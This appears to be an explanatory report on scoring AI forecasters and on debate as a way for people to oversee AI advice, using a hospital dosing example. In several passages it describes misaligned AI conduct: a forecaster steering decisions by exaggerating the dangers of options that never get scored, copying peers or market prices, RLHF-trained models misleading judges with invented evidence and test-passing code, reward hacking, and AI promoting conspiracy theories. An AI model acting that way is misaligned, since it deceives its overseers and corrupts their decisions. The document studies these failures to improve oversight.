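| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $4.50 per kg | $3.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
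| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, 2024 | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

In these examples, the experts expected faster technological change than the superforecasters did. This made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate technology, so two groups with similar overall scores can make quite different mistakes.

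### What short-range forecasts can settle

A resolved prediction can help settle a dispute only if the two sides gave it different probabilities. On the four AI results, the experts' probabilities were between 2.2 and 3.7 times as high as the superforecasters'. These results are far from independent, because faster general progress in AI would have made all four more likely. Together they therefore favour the experts' view of AI progress by less than the 65 to 1 or so that multiplying the four ratios would give. If they amounted to a single piece of evidence, they would favour it by only between about 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

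Even if one side predicted AI progress much more accurately, that would not settle the question of extinction, because someone can expect very capable AI soon and still think that people will keep it under control. In the tournament, there was no significant correlation between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-run risk. A commenter on the Institute's announcement quotes the full report's finding that the people most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators. When both groups make the same forecast, the outcome gives no reason to prefer either group's view of the long run.

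Some later questions divide the two groups more sharply. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts' forecast by 9 to 1. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters' by only 99 to 91, which is almost no evidence. The experts might therefore need only one such result to make their case, while the superforecasters would need many.

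In their 2011 essay, Gardner and Tetlock suggest that opponents in a policy debate should agree beforehand on what each expects to happen, what evidence will settle it, and when they would admit they were wrong. This would work well for the hospital, where supporters and critics of the longer dosing interval expect different blood levels within a month. People who disagree about extinction by 2100 would first have to find an event in the next few years that one side considers much more likely than the other does. Participants who were paid to argue the question for four months found few such events.

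## AI forecasters in 2026 and the questions that never get scored

Most of the experts in Tetlock's study forecast badly however well they explained themselves, and AI predictions would be of little use to overseers if they were no more accurate. By 2026 the best AI systems were forecasting public events about as well as the best people, but they were scored on questions whose answers could be checked afterwards. Overseers mostly want to know what will happen if they approve a proposal, and those forecasts are much harder to score.

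### ForecastBench and its human baseline

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a benchmark called ForecastBench, which gives AI systems 500 yes-or-no questions about the future every two weeks. Software uses public statistics to write half of them, which the Institute calls dataset questions. One example is whether riots in the Philippines will exceed their recent average. The rest are market questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. The answers can't be in any model's training data because nobody knows them yet.

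*A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) reports the benchmark's first results, in which models did significantly worse than the median superforecaster. A year later, the best model, GPT-4.5, still trailed superforecasters, with a Brier score of 0.101 compared with their 0.081, according to *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger. These scores are adjusted for question difficulty. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed several systems whose accuracy the Institute could not distinguish statistically from that of superforecasters.

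The top system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models. A test of whether it was as accurate as superforecasters gave p = 0.41, and the same test gave 0.14 to 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. These results can't rule out equal accuracy, which is weaker than showing it. The Institute says the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

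AI systems look strongest on dataset questions, where 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters in a preliminary table. The Institute thinks models may have an advantage there because they can look up a lot of data and calculate how often similar events have happened. The forecast for Ward 6 is much like a dataset question, since its answer will come from a laboratory database on a fixed date.

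The comparison with people is indirect, though, because thirty-nine superforecasters supplied the human forecasts on a single day in July 2024, and the newer AI systems have answered entirely different questions. The Institute compares the two using a statistical extrapolation, which it acknowledges becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment also objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers. Good Judgment has an interest in the outcome because it sells superforecasters' services, but teams did improve accuracy in the Good Judgment Project's experiments. The Institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 and had apparently not published any results from it by early December.

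### Copying the market

Good Judgment also objects that an AI can do well on market questions without forecasting anything. ForecastBench shows participants each question's market price from ten days before forecasts are due. Bastani and colleagues had already found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with those prices, and that it submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, compared 527 entries with the market price to find out how much forecasters add to it. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none clearly did better after a correction for the number of tests. The analysis describes this as the price the forecasters "were handed", but it used the price on the day forecasts were due, which was slightly more accurate than the earlier price they had seen. That earlier price was easier to beat,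 but 204 of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard still failed to beat it.

Only the two entries at the centre of the dispute came close to beating the market. Cassi's Brier score was 0.022 better than the market's, and the superforecasters' was 0.017 better. Each result would be significant if it were the only one tested, but the margins of error are far too wide to show which entry was more accurate. The superforecasters had also seen the market's prices, and some cited them in their written reasons.

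The Institute tested how much a price can contribute by running its own test models on the same questions with and without it. It scored them on an index where higher is better and always answering 50% earns a score of 50.

| Market questions | Index score |
|---|---|
| Test models without the price | 51.5 |
| Test models with the price | 68.1 |
| Submitting the price unchanged | 70.9 |

Even when shown the market price, the models did worse than they would have by repeating it. They had only simple instructions and no access to news, so a full forecasting system would probably score much better than 51.5 without a price. But no market trades on blood levels in Ward 6, so a hospital would want to know how well an AI forecasts without anyone else's forecast to copy. Its score on market questions doesn't measure that.

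### Metaculus's professionals

The forecasting site Metaculus runs a tournament that largely avoids this problem, because it hides the human forecasts from the AI systems, or "bots". In spring 2026, ten professional forecasters with strong records answered 99 questions. They had three days for each question and could discuss it among themselves. Metaculus compared their combined forecasts with those of the ten best bots, which it had picked by their results on other questions. If an event happens, the bots' score on that question is

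100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability),

so a negative score means that the bots thought the event less likely than the professionals did. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the average scores since the series began.

| Season | Bots' average score | Professionals significantly ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
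| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No (p = 0.935) |

If the professionals gave 50% to an event that then happened, a score of −20 would mean that the bots gave it about 41%, and a score of −0.26 would mean that they gave it 49.9%. The 95% interval from the 99 spring questions runs from −4.87 to 2.37, so either side could have a modest lead, but a gap as large as the one in 2025 is now very unlikely.

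The best individual forecasters in the summer were still human, with four of the ten professionals beating every bot. Professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. When Wilson combined all 274 bots instead of the best ten, their score fell to −12.08, so a hospital that bought an average forecasting tool should not expect the accuracy of the best ones. The seasons lasted only a few months, so they provide no evidence about long-range forecasts.

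### The subject forecasters keep getting wrong

Forecasters can do well on a mixture of questions and still be weak on one subject. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems in mathematics that year, and AI had solved one by November. A single miss proves little, but AI's gold-medal result in the Mathematical Olympiad had also surprised superforecasters. Alexander reports that some experts don't think there is a problem.

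Extending a trend worked better in at least one case. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues fitted a straight line to the models' scores and projected that AI would match superforecasters on ForecastBench in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The Institute announced likely parity four months before the projected date. The forecaster Nate Silver had expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters.

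These mistakes are a problem for people who oversee AI systems because averaging many forecasts cancels out errors in different directions, but not an error that nearly all the forecasts share. An overseer who asks an AI what next year's models will be able to do should probably expect an underestimate.

### "If we approve this, what happens?"

*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, argues that decision makers rarely know what to do with the probability of a single outcome. They need to explore alternatives and learn what would make an outcome more or less likely. A forecast that 25% of Ward 6's older patients will exceed the safety limit next month doesn't help the pharmacist choose a dosing rule. The pharmacist needs a conditional forecast for each rule. A conditional forecast gives the probability of an event if some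 action or condition occurs.

Several companies already sell conditional forecasts, but there is little evidence on how accurate they are. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems around late 2025, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The models apparently didn't fully understand what such questions mean. Alexander gives no figures, and models have improved a good deal since. The experts he spoke to in November 2026 thought AI systems were still worse at conditional questions than top superforecasters, and would not guess how they compared with an average smart person. The Institute expected results from a new test within a few months.

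Even a perfect conditional forecast may not answer the overseer's question. Alexander's example is the forecast that the economy will be worse if the Democrats win the next election. That could be true just because a bad economy turns voters against the Republicans and then persists, so it wouldn't show that electing Democrats harms the economy. To find that out, the overseer would need a causal forecast of how the election result itself would change the economy.

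The same confusion could lead the pharmacist to reject good advice. In an invented example, a hospital leaves the interval to its doctors, who mostly choose 24 hours for patients with weak kidneys. Of 200 patients over 70, half have weak kidneys.

| | Every 12 hours | Every 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Weak kidneys | 6 of 10 over the limit | 27 of 90 over the limit |
| Healthy kidneys | 18 of 90 over the limit | 1 of 10 over the limit |
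| All patients on this interval | 24% | 28% |
| If all 200 patients were on it | 40% | 20% |

The longer interval halves the risk for both kinds of patient. But an AI that forecast 28% for patients on the longer interval and 24% for those on the shorter one would predict the recorded rates exactly and earn an excellent score. A pharmacist who read the two figures as the effect of the interval would choose the shorter one, which is more dangerous.

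The last row of the table comes from making a separate forecast for each kind of patient and then weighting each one by how common that kind of patient is. For the longer interval this gives

0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 10% = 20%.

Alexander describes a way for AI forecasters to do this with many factors at once. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human team but not for an AI. The result is a causal forecast only if the factors include everything that affects both the choice and the outcome, and leave out anything the choice changes. For example, an AI that adjusted for patients' blood levels on day two would hide most of the benefit, because the interval works by lowering those levels. Alexander knows of at least one company that tries something like this, but of no studies that show how well it works.

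Researchers have begun to test causal forecasts in a computer game, where they can find out what would have happened otherwise. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) uses Freeciv, a free game about building empires. The software plays a game between AI-controlled civilisations and gives the forecaster a report on its state at turn 60. It can also reload the saved game, change one thing, and play on, so researchers can compare the two futures. The game has wars and sudden collapses as well as steady trends, so a forecaster who is too sure that a trend will continue does well only until a war breaks out. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), which uses the same benchmark for ordinary forecasts, reports that more capable models make worse forecasts "when it matters most".

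Alexander suggests that the gap between ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts might be about as large in Freeciv as in the real world, but nobody has yet shown this. *CivWorldBench* (2026), a newer benchmark that also uses Freeciv, warns that good scores on it do not validate policy recommendations for human societies.

### Forecasts about the option nobody chose

Outside a game, the hospital can observe the results of only the rule it adopts. Suppose an AI forecasts that 20% of older patients will exceed the limit with the longer interval and 40% with the shorter one. The hospital adopts the longer interval, and 20% of patients exceed the limit, as forecast. But it changed the rule because of the difference between the two figures, and nobody tests the 40%. If the true figure for the shorter interval was 15%, the change made things worse, yet the AI's record shows no mistake.

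An AI could exploit this gap. If its reward depends on the forecasts that resolve, it benefits when people choose options whose results are easy to predict. It can encourage this by making pessimistic forecasts about all the other options, since people will reject those options and the forecasts will never be scored. Training that rewards accuracy only on chosen options could produce this habit even if the AI doesn't intend it.

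A partial remedy is to leave a few decisions to chance. Suppose a hospital makes 400 decisions a year, each between two dosing intervals for one patient, and the AI forecasts the outcome under both every time. Software picks 5% of the decisions at random, about 20 a year, and settles each one with a virtual coin toss. Neither the doctor nor the AI can influence the choice in those cases, so the average score on them is an unbiased estimate of the AI's accuracy across both options. The coin toss also doesn't depend on a patient's kidney function, so comparing the patients assigned to each interval shows the effect of the interval itself, which the hospital's ordinary records could not.

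However, only about ten of the twenty cases will test an option the doctor rejected, because the coin will pick the doctor's preferred interval about half the time. The average score will also be imprecise. For a calibrated AI that always says 80%, its 95% margin of error over 20 cases is about 0.1 either way, five times the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters in 2025. Reducing the margin to 0.02 would take about 550 random decisions, or 11,000 decisions in total if 5% are still randomized.

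The hospital could use the scores from all 400 decisions if it weighted them correctly. The doctor's preferred option goes ahead 97.5% of the time, and the other goes ahead 2.5% of the time. If an option goes ahead with probability p and its forecast would earn a score of s, dividing the score by p makes its average contribution

p × (s / p) = s.

The probability cancels out, so the AI can't improve its expected score by talking people out of an option. Without the weights, an overly pessimistic forecast would count in only about ten cases out of 400 and would barely lower the AI's score. But the forecast for a rejected option counts 40 times when the coin does select it, so a few unlucky cases could determine the AI's score for the whole year.

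Random choices are also acceptable only when both options are reasonable, as in a clinical trial, so a hospital should not randomly assign a dose that its doctors believe is dangerous. But if it excludes those cases, or lets doctors override the random choice whenever they are worried, it learns nothing about whether the AI exaggerates the dangers. Randomly refusing a few proposals that the overseer had approved is often safer than approving ones the overseer had refused. This would test the AI's forecasts of what happens when nobody acts, but not its forecasts about the refused proposals.

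A rule for the whole hospital is a single decision, so there are no 400 cases to sample from. The hospital could instead randomly choose which wards adopt the new interval first and compare them with the wards that wait. With only a few wards, though, ordinary differences between them could easily hide the interval's effect.

### Questions that resolve late or never

Some forecasts can't be settled in time, whatever the overseer decides. A shorter dosing interval might cause kidney failure twenty years later, and people choosing a policy today can't wait to see whether a forecast about human extinction by 2100 was right. Overseers can still compare such forecasts with the AI's other forecasts or with other forecasters' predictions.

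Comparing an AI's forecasts with one another is a consistency check. An event can't be more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2040, for example, because the longer period includes the shorter one. Conditional forecasts have to fit together too. Suppose an AI gives a 60% chance that Ward 6 will adopt the new interval. It also says that a patient's risk of exceeding the limit is 15% if the ward adopts it and 40% if it doesn't. The patient's overall risk must then be

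0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 40% = 25%.

If the AI gives 35% when someone asks for the overall risk separately, at least one of the four figures is wrong. The pharmacist can discover this without waiting for any blood tests, though the check doesn't show which figures are wrong. De Neufville thinks AI forecasters now understand that probabilities must add up to 100%, but still sometimes apply probability incorrectly. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) suggests that independent evaluators publish how much AI systems contradict themselves across contexts or audiences.

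Inconsistent answers are good evidence of a mistake, but an AI can pass these checks by working out all its answers from the same false belief. If it says the risk is 40% whatever the hospital does, its figures will always agree. Training an AI to be consistent could therefore teach it to reconcile its answers without making any of them more accurate. Asking related questions in separate conversations makes it harder to adjust one answer to fit another, but an AI that is always wrong in the same way would still pass, so consistency is only weak evidence of accuracy.

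Peer-based scoring compares a forecast with other forecasters' predictions instead of the missing outcome. In a simple version, the penalty is the squared difference between a forecaster's probability and the median of everyone else's. If the others are well informed and make their mistakes independently, their median will usually be close to the truth, and a forecaster far from the median is probably wrong. Metaculus's "peer score" is a different measure, which compares forecasters only after a question has resolved.

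But this scoring rewards forecasters for guessing what the others will say. Suppose one AI has noticed that the hospital's ordering software already lowers doses for patients with weak kidneys. It estimates that 12% of patients will exceed the limit, but expects the other forecasters, which have missed this setting, to say 40%. Reporting 12% would incur a penalty of 0.28², or about 0.08, while reporting 40% would incur none. The scoring would discourage the AI from revealing the fact the pharmacist most needs. It would also reward an AI for copying a market price, as GPT-4.5 did on ForecastBench. If the other forecasters are copies of the same model, they may agree perfectly on the same mistake.

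The overseer could make this less tempting by settling a few randomly chosen questions. A hospital might pay for a thorough review of some cases, or follow some patients for years, without announcing in advance which ones. A forecaster who can't tell which forecasts will be checked against real outcomes does best by reporting honest probabilities for all of them, provided that those outcomes count enough toward the score. But this works only if the hospital can get an answer by spending more money or waiting a few years. Overseers can't get an early answer about extinction by 2100 at any price, so they could compare that forecast only with other forecasts.

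## Debate and one-sided advice before human judges

When no outcome will arrive in time to test an AI's answer, an overseer may have little to judge it by except the reasons given for it. In debate, the AI still gives reasons, but a second AI attacks them and a person decides. Debate is one of the main methods of scalable oversight, which aims to let people supervise AI systems on tasks they can't judge unaided.

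### Explanations selected for being convincing

Training can select explanations for their effect on the listener, which Khanna and colleagues did not do with GPT-4o's explanations to medical students. The AI researcher Paul Christiano described this danger in an early essay on Arbital, *Human arguments and AI control*. He considered calling an action good if a person would approve of it after hearing a detailed explanation of its advantages, disadvantages and alternatives. If developers train an AI to produce compelling explanations, it will choose them for their effect, whether or not they are honest. The person must then tell good actions from bad ones using only those explanations.

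Some invented numbers show how much damage selection can do. Suppose one argument for a right answer convinces the pharmacist 60% of the time, and one for a wrong answer 20% of the time. Being convinced then triples the odds that the answer is right. Now suppose the AI drafts 16 independent arguments and shows the one most likely to convince. It will almost always find a convincing argument for a right answer, and for a wrong one its chance is

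1 − 0.8¹⁶ = 97%.

Being convinced now multiplies the odds by only about 1.03. Predictions have the same weakness if the AI can choose which ones to offer, because it can pick those it expects to come true. If the pharmacist names the quantity to predict, the AI has only one attempt.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training has this effect. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for outputs that people rate highly, usually through a second model that imitates the raters. The researchers trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. They then hired people to judge the outputs and gave them three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

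| What training rewarded | Wrong outputs accepted before | After | Change in overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers: imitated ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Answers: imitated ratings of general chat replies | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programs: passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points |

The models hardly became more accurate, but their wrong answers became more consistent and cited better-chosen or more convincingly invented evidence. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead of human ratings, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. The human ratings therefore seem to have caused the problem.

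The programming result suggests that checkable predictions can mislead judges too. A test of a program is a prediction that a certain input will produce a certain output, and the judges could write and run their own tests. In one case, the original model's faulty program passed 58.3% of the full set of tests but failed the first one a judge wrote. The trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full set, yet it passed every test the judges wrote. Training had rewarded passing simple tests, which were the kind people tended to write.

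These experiments used small models and hurried judges. Later ones have mostly used AI judges, which are cheaper to use in training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) had one model propose a solution, a second criticise it and the first reply before an AI judge decided. This reduced reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task properly. But Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), reviewing recent work in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, report another team's finding that debaters trained on mathematics still learned to exploit a weaker judge, even as accuracy rose.

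### How a debate works

As a remedy, Christiano's essay suggests asking a second expert to argue against the first and rewarding whichever is more persuasive. In 2018, he, Geoffrey Irving and Dario Amodei developed this into a proposal for training AI systems. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tried a version with people in every role.

The judge reads a question with two possible answers and states a probability for each. Two debaters, each assigned one answer, write opening statements without seeing each other's. The judge then comments, asks questions and updates the probabilities, and the debaters reply in turn. After each round the judge can stop or pay a small penalty to continue. If p is the probability the judge finally gives to the correct answer and t is the number of extra rounds, the judge's score is

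log₂(p) − 0.05t.

Like the Brier score, this scoring rule rewards judges for stating what they believe. Each debater's score is the logarithm of the probability the judge gives to that debater's answer, so debaters do best by convincing the judge. An AI would receive a similar reward in training.

The control condition is called consultancy. One adviser argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge can ask questions. This is the explanation format from the dosing example under another name, with an unusually unreliable AI. If the judge accepts a share a of right answers and b of wrong ones, accuracy is (a + 1 − b)/2, so

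discrimination = a − b = 2 × accuracy − 1.

In consultancy, a judge who accepts all advice is right only half the time, so judges can't do well by accepting it blindly, as they could in many of the experiments on explanations.

### Stories the judge hasn't read

Michael and colleagues used difficult questions about science fiction stories. The debaters had the full story, while the judge saw only their arguments and the short excerpts they chose to reveal. Most of the debaters belonged to New York University's debate team.

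In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of question with AI debaters. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model that hadn't read the story picked the most persuasive one.

| Judges' accuracy | No expert | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human experts | – | 74% | 84% |
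| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 as expert | – | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI judges | 48% | 54% | 76% |

With human experts, debate raised discrimination from 48 points to 68. Under consultancy, dishonest human advisers deceived judges 40% of the time, and the overall figure implies that judges accepted about 88% of honest advice. The judges' average score under consultancy was −1.24, worse than the −1 they could have earned by answering 50% at the start and stopping. The penalty for extra rounds accounts for at most about 0.2 of the loss, so most of it came from judges being too confident when they were wrong.

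Debate made no clear difference with GPT-4 as the expert, apparently because GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74% when it argued for the right one. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, as the researchers selected more strongly for persuasiveness, AI judges became less accurate with one adviser and more accurate with two debaters. This is the strongest result in favour of debate, because it suggests that selecting for persuasiveness, which Christiano worried about, can help a judge if it applies to both sides.

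Some of the benefit of debate may come simply from hearing both sides. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) tests this by showing the judge a one-sided case for each answer, with no replies. Only a further gain from debate would be due to rebuttal. In Khan and colleagues' tests, AI judges did best after one or two rounds, which suggests that long exchanges added little. Human judges may need at least one reply, though. A quarter of the mistakes in Michael and colleagues' human debates involved a judge who stopped after the opening statements, before either debater could answer the other.

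The judges in both experiments lacked information rather than ability. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) is a wide comparison that used weaker AI models as judges and covered other kinds of gap between judges and debaters. It warns that training on such judges' verdicts after consultancy could amplify an adviser's errors. According to Carro and colleagues, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

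### Quotations that software verifies

In both story experiments, software compared each quotation with the story and marked exact matches, so the judge knew which words were genuine. Ordinary explanations lack this safeguard. The quotations were checkable claims within a larger argument that the judge couldn't check. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was true.

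In a test of this with AI judges, accuracy fell when debaters could use arguments but no verified quotations. Accuracy was highest when debaters could use only quotations, because any free text gave the dishonest side more opportunity to mislead. The DeepMind fact-checkers showed a similar pattern when the AI was wrong, and a one-round debate didn't help them.

Verified quotations can still mislead a judge, because an adviser can leave out the evidence that matters. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, human advisers quoted more of the story per round than pairs of debaters did, yet judges made more mistakes with the advisers. In 52% of those mistakes, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest adviser. In a debate, the opponent can supply that evidence, and judges reached 84% accuracy after seeing only 3.5% of the story on average. But in 46% of the debates that judges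 got wrong, the honest debater had left out important evidence.

### Judges with opinions of their own

Unlike people judging a story they have never read, overseers usually start with a view of the answer. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on people who disagreed about COVID-19. Half of the 68 judges accepted the mainstream scientific view and half were sceptical of it. GPT-4o argued, citing sources, about questions such as whether homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones.

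| | Judges right before | Judges right after |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser, arguing for the truth | 62% | 84% |
| One adviser, arguing for a falsehood | 61% | 37% |
| Debate | 63% | 70% |

(The first two rows combine results that the paper gives separately for advisers who agreed and disagreed with the judge.)

With a single adviser, judges accepted 84% of the true advice and 63% of the false, a gap of 21 points. Debate's 70% accuracy is equivalent to a gap of 40 points. Judges also gave better probabilities after debate, with an average Brier score of 0.231 compared with 0.335 after advice from a single adviser. Judges with a single adviser would have scored better, at 0.25, by ignoring the advice and always answering 50%. Debate's lead was clear among mainstream judges, but among sceptics it was under five points and could be due to chance.

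Carro and colleagues ran the newest of these comparisons, with 507 participants and with Claude Opus 4.5 acting as debater and adviser. The topics were unfamiliar scientific and technical developments, and about half the participants began with a false general belief, for example that supersonic airliners never existed. Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with one adviser.

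The improvement with debate is statistically significant, but the debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve. The percentages imply about 92 people in that group and 80 in the single-adviser group. With groups this small, the debate group's final accuracy of 57.6% is not clearly better than chance or than the single-adviser group's 48.8%. Debaters also had only three turns of up to 100 words and no shared text to quote from. The result suggests that debate can correct some false beliefs under these conditions, but judges were much less accurate than in the story experiments.

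Judges seem more likely to be right when they are more confident after a debate. When Carro and colleagues kept only judgements with at least 75% confidence, accuracy in the pooled debate groups rose from 61.3% to 74.0%. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, the same cut-off kept 65% of the questions, and accuracy on those was 94%. A hospital could act on the confident verdicts and investigate the rest.

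Debaters can also win by style. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to judge debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right. The researchers used only tricks that had already swayed at least one of six language models, so ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect. They also never let both sides use tricks in the same debate. In training, both debaters would presumably learn them, and the effects might partly cancel.

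### Knowing which answer the AI prefers

Unlike a judge in these debates, a pharmacist reviewing a recommendation knows which side the AI would choose if asked directly, and usually expects the AI to be right. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied this situation with 192 people, who answered difficult questions on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language and could question a chatbot they knew was right most of the time.

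People were 71% accurate after the conversation, while the chatbot alone was 75% accurate. Half of them had first read an argument for each answer, which didn't significantly improve overall accuracy but did make them more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. In a second experiment, people who researched an AI's answers online became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier study in which people who questioned a chatbot did better than both the chatbot and unaided people. They concluded that those people probably succeeded partly because they knew things the chatbot didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

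An accurate AI makes debate harder to use, as a calculation with Michael and colleagues' 84% shows. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time, and a debate about each answer leads the judge to the truth 84% of the time, whichever side the AI took. The odds that the AI is right start at 9 to 1. If its answer wins the debate, they become

9 × 84/16 ≈ 47 to 1, or 98%.

If its answer loses, they become

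9 × 16/84 ≈ 1.7 to 1, or 63%.

A hospital that rejected every losing answer would be right 84% of the time, less often than if it accepted every answer. It would do better to investigate the losing answers, which would make up about 23% of the total and include 84% of the AI's errors. This assumes that judges do as well on cases that are hard for the AI as on other cases, which is probably too optimistic.

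### Whether truth has an advantage

Defenders of debate respond to worries about persuasion by arguing that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of persuasion by language models, gives reasons for and against this. Human reasoning may have evolved to detect misleading claims, which would favour the truth. But a powerful enough search might find untrue arguments that feel more plausible than anything people normally encounter.

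Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this without an opponent. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with an AI that argued for or against it. About 91% of the theories were false. The table shows the average change in belief on a 100-point scale in the first three experiments.

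| | AI argued for the theory | AI argued against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

Without the instruction, the AI was about as good at spreading false beliefs as at correcting them. The instruction cut its misleading effect by about two thirds and left its corrections about as effective. Some of the reduction came from conversations in which GPT-4o failed to argue for the theory, often because the accurate facts led it to argue against it. Even when it argued for the theory, its effect was only 64% as large as the standard model's. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories, while three other leading models raised belief in them by 16 to 23 points.

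But GPT-4o could still mislead people with mostly true statements, by leaving out context or placing facts side by side to imply something false. This limits the usefulness of verified quotations, because software could confirm every sentence in such an argument and the conclusion would still be wrong, as with the explanation about ageing kidneys.

Another experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), human persuaders were significantly more effective when arguing for the truth, but AI persuaders were not. One possible reason is that people find it hard to argue for something they believe is false, and AI systems may not.

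Neither experiment refutes the defenders of debate, because nobody was there to expose the lies. When Costello and colleagues later had a second AI correct the false claims, belief in the theories fell below its starting level. In the first experiment it dropped by 19.2 points, more than the 13.6 the misleading AI had added. This supports the idea that exposing a lie can undo its effect. However, the correction came last, and participants had just learned that the first AI had deceived them, whereas a judge in a debate hears two advisers accuse each other of misleading.

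### When a debate comes down to one checkable claim

The defenders' reply is most convincing when a false answer depends on a specific false statement, the opponent can find it, and the judge can recognise the refutation. The original 2018 proposal tried to guarantee the third condition. Khan and colleagues point out that it asked the judge to decide only one small part of the argument instead of weighing the whole transcript.

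Suppose an AI defends its answer with a chain of 1,000 steps. It states what it claims to have established by the midpoint, and its opponent says which half contains an error. They divide that half the same way, and after ten rounds one step remains, since 2¹⁰ is slightly more than 1,000. The judge checks that step without needing to understand the other 999. If the step is sound, the challenge fails. The judge still relies on the opponent to choose the right half every time.

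An opponent may know that an answer is wrong but be unable to find the flaw in the argument for it, especially if the argument is deliberately tangled. Bowman (2023), in the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, says that debate with full transcripts also fails when even the simplest argument for the right answer is too complex for any human judge, or when judges have blind spots that training can't remove. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites experiments with four oversight games in which debate did best for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the supervised AI, but every method succeeded less often as the AI became stronger.

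If the judge can check claims directly, even a single adviser may be safe enough. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) analyses one-sided advice as a series of checks by a person who sometimes makes mistakes. Its guarantees depend on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person carries it out wrongly. If those rates are at most 20% and 10%, a false claim survives one check at most 30% of the time, and three independent checks at most

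0.3³ = 2.7%.

No such calculation is possible for a judge who only feels convinced.

In the dosing case, one AI might argue that the drug builds up in older patients, and its opponent might reply that the ordering software already lowers their doses. A verified quotation from the software's manual would show that the setting exists, but not that the hospital uses it. The two sides would then disagree about whether many older patients exceeded the safety limit last year, which the pharmacist could settle with one query. The debate would turn an explanation into a checkable prediction. It would also help with choosing which predictions to ask for, a problem Patil and Heinrichs left open, because an opponent rewarded for winning will look for the prediction most likely to fail.

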